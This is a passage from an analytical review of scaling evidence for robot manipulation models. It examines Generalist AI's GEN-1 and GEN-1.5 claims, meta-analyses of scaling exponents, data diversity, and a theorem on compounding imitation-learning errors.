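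Given the power law, extra data is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would lower the prediction error by 6% to 17% for exponents between 0.1 and 0.3. Over the same period, failures on the three tasks fell from 36 in every 100 attempts to one. These figures are compatible, because a small drop in error can prevent many failures when a task has tight tolerances. But the company also used reinforcement learning, which targets such residual failures. Applying GEN-1's post-training methods to the GEN-0 base model would show how much the larger pretraining run contributed, but the company has not published that comparison.

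In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. This also suggests that better pretraining improved the base model, although Generalist does not say how much of the gain came from more data and how much from the new methods.

GEN-1 was also faster. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, against roughly 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0 on identical boxes, and it packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. The box timings cover only the period from first touch to last fold. Scale probably explains little of this gain. Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, which a policy that only copies demonstrations would not normally do. The company credits learning from experience, the new inference method, and pretraining recordings of people working at natural speed,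 which teleoperation rarely captures.

The long runs are stronger evidence. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human intervention, serviced vacuum cleaners and folded boxes more than 200 times each, packed phones more than 100 times and folded 86 T-shirts. If the attempts are independent, the block-packing run implies a success rate of at least 99.8% at the 95% confidence level, and the T-shirt run implies at least 96.6%. Both figures assume that the company did not pick its best run out of several, and a run without intervention can still include fumbles that the robot corrected itself.

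### Which tasks did the company leave out?

The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* points out that box folding is the only task on which GEN-1 and a competitor clearly did the same thing. In laundry, GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, while Physical Intelligence's π0.6 had folded varied items in a home it had not seen before. The newsletter calls the π0.6 result probably more impressive as a test of novelty. It also says that no model before GEN-1 had shown such control over so many simple, dexterous tasks.

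Generalist admits that some of the tasks it attempted did not reach 99%, but it does not say how many. If GEN-1 reached 99% on six of seven tasks, it is close to a general tool for simple work, whereas six of 60 would mean the published tasks mostly show which jobs suit the model. So far, the company has said only that it expects the next generation to master a broader range of more complex tasks.

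### GEN-1.5: learning a task from one demonstration

Generalist AI changed what it measured in its third release. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports how well a robot performs a new task after a single demonstration, with no training on that task.

The method resembles giving a chatbot an example in its prompt. GEN-1.5 takes in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings, along with any language instruction, and outputs actions 100 times a second. A person first performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The operator then inserts this recording of images and movements, which the company calls a physical prompt, into the 30-second window. The robot's current view fills the rest of the window, and the model outputs actions based on both, with no change to its parameters.

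The ten test tasks were all short. IoT Tech News (2026) lists them as retrieving money from a purse, twisting the lid off a glass jar, folding paper, stacking two cups, sweeping up rubbish with a brush, opening a book cover, brushing a cube into a bowl, turning a phone upside down, unzipping a pencil pouch and removing a pad from a vacuum cleaner. With one demonstration in its context window, the model's average success rate was 59%. The company then trained it on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) for ten gradient steps, each a single adjustment of the model's parameters, which raised the average to 83%. On one further task, a single step on one minute of data gave 66.5%. Robot models have typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a task.

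Ten steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI compares this to reminding the model of something it nearly knows, which is probably right. Twelve seconds is too short to teach a robot to grasp, twist and recover from a slip, so the demonstration only shows which of the model's existing skills to use and on what object. Harvey (2026) points out in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* that the model also retains nothing afterwards, so the operator has to supply the demonstration each time.

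In another demonstration from the announcement, the model was given separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it. It did both in sequence and generated the movements in between. It also followed prompts recorded in a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulated data. After training on five minutes of data on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it could also sweep with a banana, and when given a dustpan, it scooped the block up and tipped it into the bowl. These demonstrations are striking, but they are selected examples reported without success rates.

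A useful control would be to run the same ten tasks with no prompt, or with a prompt for a different task. A model pretrained on human work might sometimes open a closed jar without being shown, because the task is obvious from the scene. The announcement gives no figures for either control. It does describe an operator prompting the model first to unzip the pouch and then to take out the money, which suggests that the prompt does direct the behaviour.

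### How new were the tasks?

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, is cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5. Li reports his warning that one-shot success depends on how much a new task differs from the pretraining data. If the model has already seen thousands of zips and jar lids, unzipping one more pouch is a modest achievement. Ted Xiao, who worked on Gemini Robotics at Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic. He called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of the field and GEN-1.5 the best result so far.

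Generalist AI addresses the same concern in its announcement, saying that it did not build the test tasks into the pretraining data and chose its prompts without regard to that data's contents. For the brush-and-bowl task, it searched the language descriptions of 1,891,392 pretraining scenes and found nothing that closely resembled the way the model used the dustpan. This is a fair start, but a description search can miss a similar movement that was labelled differently, and the company reports no such search for the other nine tasks behind the 59%. A chart of success against distance from the nearest pretraining example would address Fan's point directly.

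### What eight months of pretraining changed

The company says it did nothing specific to produce one-shot learning. It trained GEN-1.5 on randomly chosen stretches of continuous recording, without arranging examples as prompts or adding a training objective for the skill. It suggests that because physical work is repetitive, a model trained on recordings of someone tightening one screw after another learns to continue a pattern. Fan thinks the mistakes and recoveries in human recordings may also have helped.

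Pretraining therefore produced the ability, but it is less clear whether increasing the amount of pretraining did. GEN-1.5 trained for over eight months in three phases, and the number of steps it needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens, then to one, and finally to none. Training time, data, compute, architecture and algorithms all changed during those months, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

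GEN-1.5 may have trained on far more new data than GEN-1, or on much the same data many more times. At the time of GEN-0, the company said its software could read 6.85 years of recordings, or about 60,000 hours, per day of training. At that speed, one pass through half a million hours takes just over eight days, and eight months would allow nearly 30 passes. Li notes that the company has not published GEN-1.5's size, its total data or a full training recipe.

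Generalist AI compares its results with GPT-3, which averaged about 45% on a broad set of language tasks with one example and up to 65% with around 100. The comparison explains the "GPT-3 moment" label, which Radical Ventures, an investor in the company, has helped spread. The numbers are not comparable because GPT-3 used its examples without changing its parameters, whereas GEN-1.5 reached 83% only through further training. The robot figures also come from ten short tasks that the company chose.

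### How the series meets the four conditions

GEN-0 comes close to matching language models on predictable error, with a fitted law and a steady trend across all 16 task sets. The later releases add little to this evidence. Generalist had a formula in November 2025 and a much larger dataset five months later, so it could have published a forecast and then checked it. But it did not report in the GEN-1 announcement whether the new model's error fell where the formula predicted. It also has not published the exponent or the absolute compute, so the first condition is only partly met.

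There is better evidence that the gains are general. GEN-0's error fell on every task set the company tracked, and one GEN-1.5 model attempted ten different tasks, distinguished only by the prompt. Two papers from other laboratories report similar trends. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, used blind, randomised trials and found that performance rose predictably with the scale and diversity of pretraining. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* reports that success rose on 25 tasks and three types of robot as pretraining grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Neither paper tested a GEN model, and both used much less data, but they make it unlikely that Generalist's trend is specific to its own recordings.

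The GEN models' generality is still narrow because it covers only short tasks. Language models' gains extended to law exams and computer code, but nothing in the GEN series shows comparable progress on jobs that take an hour and involve many different steps. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of what robots can do, advise readers not to assume that a skill transfers to new objects or settings unless a developer has shown it. By that standard, GEN-1's 99% applies only to the tasks in the videos, and GEN-1.5's 59% only to ten simple tasks.

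The company can keep adding data for a while. Its collection nearly doubled in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, a pace of more than fourfold a year. It also has the money, having raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026, according to Dotson (2026), in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. But if data and parameters were scaled equally, matching the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take 100 times GEN-0's data, or 27 million hours. It would also take a model of 700 billion parameters, which no robot could run onboard.

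The public record contains only relative statements about whether Generalist has multiplied its compute. GEN-0's chart sets the compute of the seven-billion-parameter model to 1.0, and GEN-1.5 trained for eight months on an undisclosed number of chips. An outside replication could supply the missing figures, but it would be slow. Li cites an estimate by Ding Yan, co-chief technology officer of a Chinese robotics company, that collecting 270,000 hours of data would take about 1,000 people most of a year. Generalist could settle much of the argument far more easily by publishing one exponent and the FLOP counts of its three models.

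## Scaling experiments with published methods

Generalist AI has published a scaling law without its exponent. University groups and other companies have published their experiments in more detail, but usually with far less data. Some report exponents, some report raw scores, and a few describe cases where more data or a larger model did not help. Most vary the amount of data, a few vary model size, and very few vary training compute.

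### Pooling hundreds of papers

The first attempt to find a general rule relied on other people's experiments. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, searched papers on robot models for any that tested a model at several sizes or with several amounts of data. They fitted a curve to each series of results:

failure rate = α × x^β + γ

Here x is the data, model size or compute, β is the exponent and γ is a floor below which failures do not fall. The first version of the study covered 198 papers and the second covered 327. The table gives the average exponents without their minus signs. The last column leaves out the floor.

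| Input | First version | Second version | Increase needed to halve failures (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.271 | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Model size | 0.270 | 0.246 | 17 times |
| Compute | 0.141 | 0.141 | 136 times |

Adding 129 papers hardly changed the averages. The compute exponent did not change at all, probably because so few papers study compute. In the first version, all 24 compute curves came from one paper that tried four methods on six tasks.

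The exponents vary widely around their averages. In the first version, the data exponents had a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.24. A developer could halve failures with four times the data if the exponent were one standard deviation above the mean, but would need billions of times the data if it were one standard deviation below.

Averaging exponents across such different tasks also makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose two tasks start out equally hard, and failures fall with an exponent of 0.5 on one and 0.05 on the other. With 100 times the data, the first task has 10% of its original failures and the second has 79%, for an average of 45%. Using the average exponent, 0.275, would give 28%. For equally hard tasks, averaging exponents always underestimates the remaining failures.

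Other choices in the method favour power laws too. Sartor and Thompson excluded curves whose exponents fell outside the range from 0 to −1, about 10% of curves in the first version and 13% in the second. In some of these, performance got worse as resources grew. They reasoned that such cases don't help predict future improvement, but excluding them removes the main evidence against scaling. They also accepted series with only three data points, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can closely fit almost any three points that fall and then level off. The median study in the second version covered only a tenfold range.

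In the first version, the data exponent was 0.39 for tasks the robot had seen in training, so halving failures would take about six times the data. For new tasks it was 0.16, which means almost 90 times the data. These figures come from only 15 and 27 curves, respectively, but it is plausible that more data helps less on new tasks, which matters for anyone who hopes that robot data will produce general skills.

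### Variety and volume

A single team can avoid the pooling problem by running every test itself on the same tasks. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a real robot. They worked mainly on two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In the main experiment, they recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. They then trained separate policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments.

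The researchers tested each policy 40 times, in eight environments and with objects that it had not seen. Testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task without knowing which policy was in control, and the team divided the total by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. On pouring, the score rose from 0.05 for a policy trained in one setting to 0.88 for one trained in 32.

Lin and colleagues fitted power laws relating the gap from a perfect score to the number of objects, environments or combinations of both. The exponents ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across the two tasks, so halving the gap would take between 2.3 and 4.4 times as many of them. The number of demonstrations had a much weaker effect. When the team fixed the numbers of environments and objects at 16 and 64, the pouring score was 0.48 with 64 demonstrations, 0.76 with 200 and 0.73 with 6,400. They estimated that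 scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations in both tasks.

Their raw scores also allow a direct comparison of variety and volume. In each row below, the policy was trained on about 456 pouring demonstrations in total.

| Settings | Demonstrations per setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 114 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.77 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over more settings improved the policy, but not indefinitely. With only about 228 demonstrations in total, the score peaked at 0.69 with eight settings and fell to 0.58 with 32 settings of seven demonstrations each. The team recommends about 50 demonstrations per setting for tasks of this difficulty. Following that advice, four people collected the data for two new tasks in one afternoon. The resulting policies, again tested in unfamiliar environments, folded towels in 87.5% of attempts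 and unplugged chargers in 90%.

Each of these policies was trained on a single task, so the study shows how a robot learns to pour in new kitchens but not how it learns many different tasks. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) tested the effect of more data on a model pretrained on many tasks, keeping the mixture diverse as the dataset grew. The average score rose slowly, from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The first and last scores imply that the gap to a perfect score shrinks with an exponent of about 0.10, close to the figure for text. At that rate, halving the remaining gap would take nearly 1,000 times the data.

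The paper reports a correlation of −0.99 for its power law, but this is weak support because the fit has only four points, one of which uses a substituted value. That point is for a model without any pretraining, and since a power law cannot include zero data, the paper uses the amount of fine-tuning data instead.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says the most consistent finding in robot scaling research is that the diversity of data matters more than its volume. This affects the third of the four conditions, whether developers can keep multiplying their data. A company can double its hours of data by recording longer in the same warehouse, but if diversity matters more, it has to keep finding new places, objects and tasks. Counting hours alone will overstate how much useful data it has added.

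### Does pretraining beat training on one task?

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, from the Toyota Research Institute, is the most careful published test of whether pretraining helps robots at all. The institute pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including 545 hours of its own that covered 532 tasks. It compared this policy with others of the same design, each trained from scratch on a single task. The comparison used 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones, with 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts for most combinations of task, policy and test condition.

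After fine-tuning on a task, the pretrained policy matched the single-task policies with a third to a fifth of the task-specific data. The difference was clearest on hard tasks. The single-task policy never fully set a breakfast table, and the pretrained policy made more progress with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them.

On easier tasks, pretraining mainly made the policy more robust. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on only three of 16 simulated tasks from pretraining. When the researchers changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, it was better on ten of the 16. Testing only under normal conditions could therefore understate the benefit of pretraining.

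The institute also varied the pretraining data, using a quarter, half, or all of its own tasks, or all of them plus 1,150 hours of public robot data. Success rates on the five simulated test tasks were too low to separate the models, so the researchers measured how much of each task the robot completed. Every increase in pretraining data gave a statistically significant gain when the models had 15% of the task-specific data, but the amount of pretraining mattered less when they had plenty. The experiment changed the number of tasks and hours together, and the paper does not fit a scaling exponent to the results.

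This study deserves more trust than most because it reports its own problems. After the tests, the researchers found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. They could not repeat the real trials, so they ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected policy did about the same under normal conditions and better under changed ones, which suggests that the main results slightly understate the value of pretraining.

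### The larger studies of 2026

Two companies extended these tests to 20,000 hours. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Robbyant pretrained LingBot-VLA on recordings of people teleoperating nine types of two-armed robot. Success rates were still rising at 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar on each of the three robot types in the scaling test.

The absolute results are much less impressive. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks and four robot types, the better version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.9% of attempts and completed about 35% of the steps on average, even after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations per task. On one robot, it succeeded every time at one task and never at many others. A rival model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, averaged 7.3% overall but 14.3% on the one robot that featured heavily in its pretraining, which is another sign that a dataset's contents matter as well as its size.

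*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* also reports real-robot tests of Xiaomi's four models, which were pretrained on 2,500 to 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper data. After the same post-training on robot data, each model attempted four household tasks in rooms it had not seen. The success rate was 26% without pretraining on actions, 53% with the first 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000. The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 added 22.

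Xiaomi's project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* says that success rises "steadily and predictably". The technical paper describes this pattern more accurately. It also reports no sign of saturation, but adds that the gains become smaller as the data grows. Xiaomi published no fitted formula or forecast, so nobody has tested whether the rise is predictable.

Two further studies covered wider ranges with world-action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes models pretrained on 300 to 30,000 hours of data and tested, without further training, on skills in unfamiliar conditions. Success rates kept rising substantially between 5,000 and 30,000 hours. Most skills improved, though some fluctuated along the way. On one robot with little data of its own, five of the six groups of skills with less than two hours of recordings went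 from no successes to some, which is good evidence that data from one machine can help another.

The researchers did not use the same training compute for every dataset size, so part of the gain could have come from longer training. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping compute fixed while increasing the data from 200 to 3,000 hours. Success in unfamiliar conditions still rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours. More data can therefore help even without more compute, at least up to 3,000 hours.

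The table shows how wide a range each experiment covers. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Study | What varied | Range | Orders of magnitude | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Environments and objects | 1 to 32 | 1.5 | Score on a real robot |
| Lin and colleagues | Demonstrations | 64 to 6,400 | 2.0 | Score on a real robot |
| *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* | Demonstrations | 100,000 to 1 million | 1.0 | Task score |
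| *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* | Tasks and hours | about 140 to 1,700 hours | 1.1 | Share of task completed, in simulation |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | Hours | 3,000 to 20,000 | 0.8 | Success and progress |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Hours | 2,500 to 20,000 | 0.9 | Action error and success |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Parameters | 2.6 to 10.5 billion | 0.6 | Action error and success |
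| *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* | Hours | 200 to 3,000 | 1.2 | Action error and success |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | Hours | 300 to 30,000 | 2.0 | Success |

Some studies of human video cover similar ranges, such as 250 to 10,000 hours in *IronMind* (2026). By contrast, the 2020 scaling laws for language models held over six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute.

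### Why an eightfold range says so little

Xiaomi varied the amount of data by a factor of eight and the full parameter count by a factor of only four, although the model names (2B, 5B and 10B) suggest a factor of five. Very different curves look almost the same over such short ranges.

The problem is visible in Xiaomi's own success rates, which correspond to failure rates of 47% at 2,500 hours of data, 31% at 10,000 and 25% at 20,000. The table compares three curves that pass through the first and last of these points. The first is a power law with an exponent of 0.30. The second flattens out at a failure rate of 15%. The third is a straight line against the logarithm of the hours, the form that several of the 2026 studies use.

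| Hours of data | Observed failures | Power law | Flattens at 15% | Straight line on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 31% | 30% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100,000 | | 15% | 19% | 8% |
| 1 million | | 8% | 16% | below zero |

Within the tested range, the three curves differ by at most about three percentage points. At a million hours, the power law predicts half as many failures as the flattening curve. The straight line reaches zero failures, which no real robot will achieve, at about 212,000 hours, so it can only be a local approximation. A company deciding whether to pay for a million hours of recordings would get a different answer from each curve, although all three are based on the same three measurements.

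Measurement error makes it even harder to choose between the curves. Xiaomi's success rates for storing shoes were 58%, 75% and 92% for the three model sizes, which would match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If the company made 12 attempts at each of the four tasks, the 75% average has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which is several times larger than the gap between the curves.

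*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* reports an R², the usual measure of how well a curve fits, of 0.97 for success against the logarithm of the hours of data. This fit is based on five dataset sizes, and any smooth curve that rises and gradually slows would fit five points like these about as well, so the high R² does not show that the relationship is logarithmic.

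Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some error would remain however much data they added, but say that six data points are too few to justify fitting a third parameter for it. Without that parameter, their formula predicts that the mouse task would reach a score of 0.99 with 1,191 settings, 37 times as many as they tested. They leave testing this prediction to future work. The formula already fails at the bottom of its range, where it gives a score below zero for a policy trained in one setting.

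Researchers can test a scaling curve by fitting it to small models and checking its forecasts for larger ones. *RoboJEPA* (2026) does this for world models, comparing four formulas that relate prediction error to training compute. On the held-out results, the standard power law's forecasts were off by two to three times as much as those of a "second-order" version, which lets the exponent change as compute grows. A power law can therefore fit well and still forecast poorly, though this result is about how well models predict the scene, not how often they succeed at a task.

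Xiaomi could run a similar check on its success rates. It trained its main model on more than 100,000 hours of data, and for that amount the three curves predict failure rates of 15%, 19% and 8%. Several hundred attempts at the same four tasks would probably show which curve is closest. Until someone does this, the 2026 studies show that more data still helps at 20,000 or 30,000 hours, but not how much the next tenfold increase would help. The first of the four conditions is predictable improvement over several orders of magnitude, and none of the studies in the table covers more than two.

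### Action error and success rate

Action error is much easier to measure than success rate because it doesn't require running a robot. If it reliably predicted success, laboratories could tune their models using only recordings.

The two measures often improve together when only the amount of data changes. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* and the human-video study *EgoScale* report close fits for both measures. In the pouring experiment by Lin and colleagues, the correlation between action error and score was −0.98 as the number of settings grew, but only −0.73 when they varied only the objects. Going from eight objects to 16 raised both the error and the robot's score.

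Action error can also lead a developer to choose the worse training method. The same team compared full fine-tuning of the vision part of the policy with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. LoRA had the lower action error, 0.0049 against 0.0060 for full fine-tuning, but it scored lower on the robot, 0.72 against 0.90.

Xiaomi's results show that the choice of measure can change a conclusion about scaling. Action error varied less across the three model sizes than across the four amounts of data, so Xiaomi inferred that data was the main bottleneck. But eight times the data raised the success rate by 22 percentage points and four times the parameters raised it by 18, so per doubling, model size helped at least as much as data. This comparison is rough because it covers so few tasks, but it gives little reason to stop scaling models at five billion parameters.

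The two measures also give different exponents. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the exponents for action error ranged from 0.08 to 0.32, well below the 0.47 to 0.84 for task scores from the same policies. This undermines Sartor and Thompson's claim, in the first version of their meta-analysis, that performance improves faster with scale in robotics than in language, because they compared failure rates for robots with prediction loss for text. A small fall in error can produce a large fall in failures, so the robot exponents would look better even if the models learned at the same rate.

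### When more did not help

Several studies found no benefit from scale, and some found that it hurt performance. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) trained three kinds of policy on five simulated tasks with different numbers of demonstrations. For many combinations of policy and task, success did not rise steadily with more demonstrations, and in some cases it fell. The paper suggests that a single task needs relatively few examples, and that larger datasets contain more varied movements, which can be harder to copy.

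These failures fit the plateau that Lin and colleagues found when they added demonstrations without adding places or objects, and they do not contradict the gains from pretraining. They matter to a business that wants one robot to do one job, because recording thousands more examples of that job may waste money.

*Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the argument for scale, because it involves broad pretraining. The researchers trained an action encoder, a network that turns movements into a compact description, on recordings of human hands. Success on later robot tasks rose from 40.9% with 10 hours of recordings to 57.8% with 500 hours, but did not improve further with 3,000 hours. Neither a larger encoder nor more pretraining compute consistently helped.

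The researchers think their training objective may be partly responsible. It trains the network to distinguish each recording's movements from those in every other recording. In a large dataset many recordings show nearly the same movement, so the network learns to treat similar actions as different. A better objective might restore the gains, but a developer using a flawed one would see the same plateau and could easily blame the data. The survey *Physical AI* similarly lists missing sensors, an inadequate model and an unsuitable objective as possible causes of a plateau.

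Enlarging the network also gives mixed results. Lin and colleagues used a policy whose two main parts process images and generate actions. Enlarging the image part raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. Enlarging the action part gave scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83. The final drop may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. For that task, seeing the bottle was apparently harder than deciding how to move, so a scaling law for total parameters would not have shown which parameters were useful.

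Without fine-tuning, Toyota's pretrained policy was no better than the single-task policies in any of the eight real-world comparisons, and it was significantly worse in three. After fine-tuning, it succeeded in only a third of attempts at turning a cup upside down in simulation, much less often than the policy trained on that task alone. In almost half of the attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Pretraining can therefore improve average performance and still leave a policy too unreliable for a particular use.

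Results like these are probably underreported. Companies have little reason to announce that a larger dataset did not help, and the largest meta-analysis left out the curves that got worse. The many rising curves are therefore evidence of what scaling can do with a good recipe, and an average attempt will probably gain less.

### The missing compute experiments

None of the manipulation studies in the table was designed to measure how success changes with training compute. For manipulation policies, robot developers have published nothing like the 2022 experiments on how to split a language model's compute budget between model size and data. *Physical AI* concludes that researchers have established neither the compute-optimal size of a robot policy nor scaling exponents that apply across robots and tasks.

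The nearest example, *DeepFleet* (2025), comes from a different kind of robotics and describes models that predict the movements of fleets of mobile robots in warehouses. For one design, the researchers found the best model size at each compute budget and showed that this size followed a power law over two orders of magnitude. For another, which represents each robot and its surroundings, the training runs were too short to reveal the best size, so they did not fit a law. The method works outside language, but predicting warehouse traffic is very different from folding a shirt, and the result concerns only prediction loss.

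Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap using the companies' results. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) notes that the large efforts use private datasets and often undisclosed amounts of compute, and rarely report the finer details of training. The paper releases a dataset and software for large-scale training and evaluation so that other groups can run controlled comparisons. For now, a developer planning a run with ten times the compute has to guess how to divide it between a larger model and more data.

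## Why small errors grow when actions are continuous

Lowering a policy's action prediction error is worthwhile only if the robot then completes more tasks, and one reason it may not is that errors compound. If each step enlarges a deviation by even a few per cent, a mistake too small to notice can grow large enough over a long task to make the robot fail.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that errors can grow this way even in systems that look safe. In the worst case, the data a robot needs would grow exponentially with the length of the task, which would make scaling much harder for robots than it was for language models.

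### Training error and execution error

In the theorem, the robot's state at step t is a list of real numbers, x_t, and its action is another list, u_t. The dynamics, f, determine the next state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

For the shirt-folding robot, f describes how the arms, the cloth and the table respond to each command. The learner is not given f. It has only n recorded demonstrations, each H steps long, and it cannot practise or get more from the expert. H is called the horizon, and at 50 actions a second, a two-second movement has a horizon of 100.

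The training error is the distance between the policy's actions and the expert's in states the expert visited, summed over the H steps. The execution error is the extra penalty when the policy controls the robot itself, with each step's penalty between zero and one. When errors compound, the execution error is much larger than the training error.

Nobody would be surprised to see errors grow in a precarious system, such as a broom balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore assume the opposite, a strong property called exponential stability. If two copies of the system start slightly apart and receive the same actions, they draw together:

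gap after t steps ≤ C × ρ^t × starting gap

Here ρ is below 1, and C is a constant that allows some temporary growth. With ρ = 0.9 and C = 1, a gap of 1 cm shrinks to 3.5 mm after ten steps and 0.05 mm after fifty. The effect of one wrong action fades in the same way. The theorem assumes this stability both for the system on its own and with the expert in control.

If the system were also stable with the learned policy in control, the execution error would be at most a fixed multiple of the training error, no matter how long the task is. But a policy can copy the expert closely and still react badly to small deviations absent from the expert's demonstrations.

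### What the theorem proves

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of stable problems in which a learner can reduce the training error to about n^(−s/k). The number s measures how smooth the expert's behaviour is, and k is the number of dimensions the learner has to cover. They then prove that for any learning method that produces a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family has

execution error ≥ constant × min(1.05^H × n^(−s/k), cap)

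A simple policy reacts only to the current state, changes its average action smoothly as the state changes, and adds the same random noise, if any, in every state. The cap exists because the penalty for each step is limited, and the cap's level depends on how abruptly the policy's actions may change.

The result holds for any method that trains only on the demonstrations, including behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded experience. A better optimiser would not help. The error growth occurs with a fixed probability, so it isn't limited to a few rare runs.

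### Two systems the learner cannot tell apart

The proof uses two systems with different dynamics and different experts. Each system is stable both on its own and when controlled by its expert. Its state has two coordinates, which can be thought of as forward and sideways. In the demonstrations that matter, the expert never drifts sideways, so the recordings contain no information about how to correct a sideways drift, and they are identical for the two systems.

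The learner still has to choose a correction. Suppose it responds to a sideways deviation with a push of a times that deviation. If the learner copies the expert's forward behaviour and the paper's adjustable parameter is set to 0.2, each step multiplies the deviation by:

- 1.2 + a in system 1
- −0.95 + a in system 2

A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That requires a to be between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, so no value works for both. The best compromise, −0.125, makes the deviation grow by 7.5% a step in either system, to nearly 1,400 times its original size after 100 steps.

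Both systems are stable on their own, so doing nothing would be safe. But system 1 is stable only because its forward and sideways movements influence each other, and copying the expert's forward behaviour cancels part of that influence. The learner can avoid the resulting instability only by departing from the expert where the demonstrations clearly show what the expert does. That departure is also an error, which is why there is a cap.

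The first sideways deviation comes from a separate set of demonstrations, in which the expert follows a curve too complicated to learn exactly from n examples. The small remaining error moves the robot sideways, and the deviation then grows. This argument depends on the dynamics f being unknown, because a learner that knew f could rule out every policy that makes the system unstable.

### Why words are easier to imitate

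For discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps in the task, H. Suppose a model chooses the wrong move once in 10,000 steps and the task has 100 steps. It has at most a 1% chance of making any mistake, and a mistake can spoil at most 100 steps, so the expected loss is at most one step. In general, the expected loss is at most H² times the error rate, so doubling the length of the task quadruples this limit.

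Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that even this growth is avoidable. They train with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that language models use. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they bound a measure of the difference between the policy's complete sequences and the expert's:

difference ≤ 2 × log(|Π|/δ) / n

|Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The horizon H does not appear.

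Both proofs rely on the learner matching the expert exactly most of the time. A language model can do this by picking the same word as the expert, which leaves the text so far identical. But a robot policy that predicts 41.3001 degrees instead of 41.3 counts as wrong, even though the error is tiny. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a smooth curve from n exact points. The average error falls to about 1/n, yet the chance of matching a new point exactly is zero. If a proof counts mismatches, there would be one at every step, making its guarantee useless.

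Rounding each joint angle to one of a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces a small error that can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that rounding adds a loss proportional to H² times the rounding error if the system is stable and the policy chooses among the rounded actions with probabilities that change gradually between similar states. The paper also constructs a rounding scheme, of the kind a network might learn, that has a tiny average error on the demonstrations but loses a fixed share of the reward at every step once the robot acts. Treating actions as tokens can therefore make robot learning more like language modeling, but only under conditions that language modeling doesn't need.

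### What exponential growth would cost in data

The cost follows from combining the theorem with a scaling law. Suppose that training error follows a power law with exponent a (no longer the size of the sideways push), and that errors grow by a factor A at each step:

training error = c × n^(−a)

execution error = A^H × c × n^(−a)

To keep the execution error at a chosen level, n has to rise in proportion to A^(H/a).

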